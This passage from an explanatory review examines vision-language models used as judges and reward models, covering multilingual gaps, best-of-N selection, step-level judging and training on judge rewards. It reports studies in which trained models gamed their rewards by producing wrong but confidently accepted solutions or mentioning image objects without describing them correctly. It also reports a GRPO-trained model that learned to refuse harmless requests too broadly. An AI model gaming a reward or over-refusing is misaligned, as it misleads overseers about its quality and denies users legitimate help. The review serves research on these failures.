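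Most models scored lowest in Kazakh, the only low-resource language in the test. The losses of 7.6 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 10.1 for Gemma-3-27B are too large to be due to chance, though smaller differences between languages could be. The translated version of Multimodal RewardBench, which has more pairs, shows the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 63.2% in English to 52.1% in Kazakh, while GPT-5-Mini fell only from 71.3% to 70.7%.

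Position bias was also larger outside English. For the InternVL-3.5 models, the average difference between the two orders was 15.8 points in English and 31.2 points in other languages. For Qwen3-VL, it was 11.0 and 14.4 points.

### Whether the translations are to blame

A bad translation could make a good judge look weak, so Laskar and colleagues checked the translations in several ways:

- Two automatic measures of translation quality gave averages of 0.91 and 0.85. A person inspected samples that scored below 0.75, and the researchers retranslated the bad ones, dropping any that still scored too low.
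- They translated the data back into English, and an annotator rated about 200 examples. Of these, 55.7% were perfect, 43.8% had minor problems and 0.5% had major errors.
- A native speaker of Bengali rated 300 translations directly and found 73% perfect, 27% good and none bad.

No Kazakh speaker checked the Kazakh version directly, but GPT-5 lost only about one point in Kazakh, so the translations evidently preserved most of the information needed to judge the answers. A weaker model may still have more trouble with awkward wording. When the researchers used the cheapest Gemini translator instead, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, a larger drop than the one from English to Kazakh. The ranking of the Qwen3-VL models stayed the same.

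Results in one low-resource language are weak evidence about the others. Low-resource languages are also underrepresented in text-only research. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found only eight in which at least half of the languages tested were low-resource. Translated benchmarks keep the original requests and pictures, so they don't test whether a judge understands local signs, customs or expectations of a good answer.

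Laskar and colleagues also tested training as a remedy, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on the labels of the translated Multimodal RewardBench. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the multilingual VL-RewardBench was 10% higher than that of the original model prompted to give reasons. The gain isn't reported by language, so the model may have become a better judge overall without narrowing the gap for Kazakh.

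## What happens when a judge selects answers or supplies the reward

Benchmarks measure a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. Judges that score higher on these benchmarks also tend to select better answers from a larger set. Supplying the reward during training is a harder test, because the model being trained changes its answers in response to the judge.

### Best-of-N tests

Li and colleagues tested answer selection on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. Two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question, and each of six judges picked one by comparing the answers in pairs. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with how much their selections improved the VLMs' results, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 35.7%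 to 52.5%.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. For each of its four tasks, they took a separate benchmark and had a stronger and a weaker model produce eight answers to each request. Each of seven judges then chose a winner by knockout. The quality of the chosen answers correlated with the judges' scores on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* at above 0.8 for every task and model. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 32% to 45%, and the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%.

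A knockout among eight answers takes seven comparisons. Suppose only one answer is right, and the judge prefers it to any wrong one with probability *p*. The right answer must win three rounds, so the judge selects it with probability *p*³. This probability is 34% for *p* = 0.7 and 51% for *p* = 0.8, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Even a mediocre judge can therefore help a lot, and a moderate difference in the judge's accuracy becomes a larger difference in how often it selects the right answer.

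### What six or seven judges can show

A correlation from so few judges is imprecise. For *n* judges and a correlation *r*, the usual approximate 95% range is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Test | Judges | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, Qwen2-VL-7B | 6 | 0.946 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6 | 0.914 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
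| *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, lowest possible value | 7 | 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.97 |

All the ranges are above zero, so some relationship is likely, and the evidence is stronger because it appears in every test. But the tests within each study used the same judges, so they are not independent. A high correlation can also come mostly from the gap between very weak and very strong judges, so it doesn't show that a judge scoring 70% on the benchmark will select better answers than one scoring 67%.

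General ability could also explain much of the correlation. A model that can solve an exam question can recognise the right answer among eight, and it will probably do well on a judging benchmark too. The overlap is especially large for VL-RewardBench, since some of its reasoning questions come from MMMU-Pro. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need judges that answer the questions equally well but differ in benchmark accuracy, and six or seven judges are too few for that.

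These tests also used judges of very different ability on fairly broad tasks. The relationship does not always hold within a single method. For example, the scoring layer chose captions with fewer invented objects even though its benchmark scores fell.

### Judging one step at a time

A solution to a mathematics problem may contain a mistake in the middle and still reach the right answer. A step-level judge, often called a process reward model, scores each step separately. If a solution has *K* steps with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, a selector can rank it by the average of its last *n* scores:

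$$S_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=K-n+1}^{K} s_k$$

With *n* = 1, only the final step counts, which amounts to judging the whole answer. With *n* = *K*, every step counts equally.

In *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared judging whole answers with judging individual steps on five benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote 24 solutions to each question, and seven VLMs scored the steps from 1 to 5. Whole-answer judging was better on four of the benchmarks, but only by 0.3 points on average. Step-level judging was 1.7 points better on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied how many of the final step scores they averaged, using the last two or four worked best, though using the last two was only about half a point better than using the last score alone.

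On two benchmarks, a VLM's own accuracy had almost no correlation with its usefulness as a step-level judge, although the correlation was higher for whole-answer judging. GPT-4o was the best of the seven models at answering questions but did poorly in both judging roles. Tu and colleagues suggest that it tends to overrate answers. If a judge gives most solutions top marks, its scores can't be used to tell those solutions apart.

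GPT-4o was the best selector in the test by Li and colleagues, where it compared pairs of answers written by other models. A lack of general ability therefore can't fully explain its problem in the step-level test. There, it scored its own solutions and may have accepted mistakes it had just made.

The judges also helped less on problems that depended more on the image. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy across the seven judges on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams.

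| Selection | Problems that depend mostly on text | Problems that depend mostly on the image |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o's default answer) | 58.9% | 51.0% |
| Whole-answer judge | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Step-level judge | 62.0% | 48.9% |

On the image-heavy problems, GPT-4o's default answers were better than those the judges selected from 24 generated answers per problem. The judges may still have been better than random selection, because randomly sampled answers are often worse than the default.

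Tu and colleagues trained a dedicated step-level judge, a scalar model with 3 billion parameters, on 73,600 scored steps and tested it on 600 questions. The answers it selected were correct 31.5% of the time, compared with 30.2% for its untrained base model and 30.6% for URSA, a larger step-level model trained on over a million examples. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In one geometry problem, URSA gave a correct three-step solution a lower score than a four-step solution that mistook a side of a parallelogram for its height.

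Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 16 slightly improved the selections of both trained models. All three untrained VLMs did worse, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 29.0% to 26.7%. The changes are small, but they are consistent with extra candidates giving a judge more chances to make its usual mistakes.

### Why optimisation amplifies a fixed error

Suppose one in ten of a model's answers contains invented details that lead the judge to rank it above any answer without them. When the judge selects from eight answers, it will choose one with invented details 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). With sixteen answers, the figure is 81%.

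Training can go further because it changes which answers the model writes. Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training succeeds fully, the probability of each answer *y* becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original probability, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the judge gives answers with invented details a reward of 0.9 and all others 0.7. The share of answers with invented details then depends on the penalty:

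| Penalty | Answers with invented details | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.72 |
| *β* = 0.2 | 23% | 0.75 |
| *β* = 0.1 | 45% | 0.79 |
| *β* = 0.05 | 86% | 0.87 |

The reward rises steadily while the answers get worse. This is reward hacking, in which the model raises the judge's score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. It can happen without any intent to deceive. The preferences for detail, pictures and length described earlier are consistent, so they harm training more than random errors do, and more than their effect on benchmark accuracy suggests.

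### Measured cases with images

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), one of the main ways multimodal models hack rewards is by guessing from language instead of looking at the image. If the reward depends mostly on the text, training does little to make the model use the image.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports the most systematic measurements. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones, and compared three automatic rewards. The first scored the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals, the second also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added keywords for things in the image. Qwen3-VL-235B then classified the trained models' answers. The table gives the share of answers it classified as reward hacking, on clearly harmless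 or clearly risky requests.

| Model size | Form only | With answer keywords | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but with the first reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Adding image keywords increased hacking at every size, because a model could mention the right objects without describing them correctly.

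These rewards came from simple rules rather than a judge. In a separate experiment on charts, a VLM judge checked whether answers were grounded in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that visual evidence helps when the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the task and the check. The same VLM also appears to have supplied the reward and graded the results, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that VLM scores highly.

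*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a clearer failure, in which a VLM was the only source of reward. The VLM watched an agent attempt a simulated assembly task and decided whether the agent had completed it. It often reported success too early. The reward from the VLM rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

A reward model trained on human preferences can fail too. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on Qwen3-VL-4B as one baseline for their own method. On SIUO, which tests risks that arise from combining an image with a request, the share of safe answers rose from 43.7% to 70.7%. But the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%, and the share that were both safe and effective fell from 40.7% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-VL-4B learned to refuse too broadly.

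The reward alone doesn't explain this result, because with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the share of answers that were both safe and effective rose slightly, to 43.1%. But GRPO isn't always the more fragile choice. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compared it with two other algorithms under a deliberately bad reward and found GRPO the most consistently resistant.

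### Better judges under the same pressure

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines whether the judge's own ability or its advantage over the model being trained determines how quickly and how far training exploits the judge's errors. The experiment used only text, but it included a control that most multimodal studies lack.

Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using a frozen judge to decide whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. The study tested 12 combinations of model and judge, with two to four runs of each. The table covers the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters. Judge accuracy, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random right solution above a random wrong one, which is close to pairwise accuracy.

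| Judge | Judge accuracy | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions actually right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
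| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| True answers as the reward | – | – | 33% → 32% |

The accepted wrong solutions were usually fluent and confident, with an ordinary mistake in the setup or arithmetic. No combination improved accuracy by more than 4 points on average at any stage. The judge may not be why the smaller model improved so little, since rewarding true answers didn't clearly help it either. But the judge does explain the large falls in accuracy, which did not occur when true answers were rewarded. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points (95% range 1.3 to 9.6) when true answers were rewarded, but showed no detectable gain with any judge.

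Judges with higher initial accuracy tended to be hacked less. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between initial accuracy and the depth of the hacking was −0.69 (95% range −0.94 to −0.14). But initial accuracy was only a rough predictor. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B differed by less than 6 points in accuracy before training. During training, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B accepted wrong solutions rose by 37% of the maximum possible increase, while OLMo-2-7B's rose by 85%.

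Wang could not determine which factor sets the speed of hacking. Two preplanned comparisons contradicted the idea that a larger advantage for the judge over the trained model delays hacking, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the explanations. The judges answered with a single word and no reasoning, and training had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Judges that reason first, or such a penalty, might give better results.

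### When an agent follows an evaluator's preferences

A judge can also narrow an agent's behaviour without changing the model's parameters. In Liu's *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), an agent had 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. Each strategy had a weight that determined how often the agent used it. In each round, the agent tried one strategy, and a judge compared the result with a step-by-step answer. A win raised the strategy's weight by 8%, and a loss lowered it by 4%.

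DeepSeek's chat model generated the agent's answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the step-by-step strategy had 48.4% of the total weight after 16 rounds, and the three visual strategies together had 9.1%. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, the weights were much more even.

The published update rule can't produce the GPT-4o result. A strategy that starts with one eleventh of the weight and wins all 16 rounds reaches only about 25%:

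$$\frac{1.08^{16}}{1.08^{16} + 10} \approx 0.255$$

The experiment must have differed from its description in some way, so the figure of 48.4% is unreliable.

Liu also tested whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, and the reverse. The main comparison had 66 repetitions across five judges, and DeepSeek judged itself in 30 of them. Preferences carried over strongly with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, but the measured effect was exactly zero in 29 of the 30 self-judged repetitions. Liu interprets this as near-complete immunity. An exact zero is odd, though, because two runs with random choices should end with at least slightly different weights. The zeros could mean that the weights hardly changed.

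Only ten of the 66 repetitions used real images. The other visual tasks were text descriptions, which gave the visual strategies little visual information to use. The step-by-step strategy was both the baseline and one of the options, which favoured it from the start. The study raises a reasonable concern about feedback loops, but these limitations make it weak evidence that self-evaluation is safer. Evenly spread weights also don't show that a judge is accurate, since uninformative judgements could leave them even too.

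### Training that appeared to work

Training on a judge's rewards does not always lead to reward hacking. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes models trained to write animation code using rewards from a VLM judge. The researchers tested the models with a different VLM and also had people evaluate the animations, which took about 30 hours per model. People and the test VLM agreed on 88.2% of the 7B model's outputs after supervised fine-tuning and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. For a 32B model, they agreed on 86.9% after reinforcement learning.

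If the model had learned to exploit the judge, agreement with people should have fallen, so the result is good evidence against severe hacking in this task. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported whether the remaining disagreements increasingly favoured the model, because that can happen while overall agreement stays steady.

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model to find the parts of an answer that misdescribe the image, and penalises those parts instead of giving the whole answer one score. The share of errors it detected fell early in training and then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was not exploiting the reward model, because exploitation would have kept lowering the share. But the share could also level off once the model had learned to produce errors that the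 reward model misses. An independent check, like the human evaluation of the animations, would be more convincing.

### Training a generator and a critic together

PrefMind, the method by Zou, Hong and colleagues, updates the judge during training instead of keeping it frozen. It starts with two copies of the same VLM, a generator that writes answers and a critic that judges them. For each pair of answers with a human preference label:

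1. The critic compares the answers and explains its choice.
2. The generator reads the explanation, but not the choice, and judges the pair itself.
3. The critic reads the generator's reasons and judges again.
4. If the generator's judgment and the critic's second judgment both match the human label, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. The critic compares it with the original, and this verdict sets the generator's reward.

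The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on 39,369 pairs. The table shows how many points the generator gained over the untrained model, along with the best competing method for writing answers.

| Model size | Judging accuracy | Answer quality (average of eight measures) | Best competing method for answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | +8.1 | +2.4 | GRPO, +4.3 |
| 4B | +3.3 | +2.4 | PPO, +1.1 |
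| 8B | +4.8 | +3.5 | PPO, +1.8 |

PrefMind performed best at the two larger model sizes but not at 2B. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on the benchmarks that needed a judge, so its biases may have affected the results.

Models that judged more accurately did not always write better answers. At 4B, the models trained with PPO and GRPO judged pairs more accurately than PrefMind's generator but improved less at writing answers. Giving more weight to judging during training raised PrefMind's judging accuracy by 1.5 points but reduced its gain in answer quality. When a single model served as both generator and critic, it judged about as well as the separate models, but its answers improved by only 0.4 points instead of 2.4. The discussion between generator and critic wasn't always useful either, since the critic became less accurate after reading the generator's reasons.

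The human labels keep the two copies from rewarding mistakes they share. Because it relies on these labels, PrefMind would not count as self-evolving under the definition in Jiang's *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which requires the agent to improve without human input once it has started. Jiang also argues that a claim of self-improvement needs a comparison with a system that has the same budget but does not self-evolve. A similar comparison would be useful here because PrefMind probably used more computing than most of its competitors. All the methods used the same training pairs and model sizes, but PrefMind trains two models and generates several judgments for each pair.
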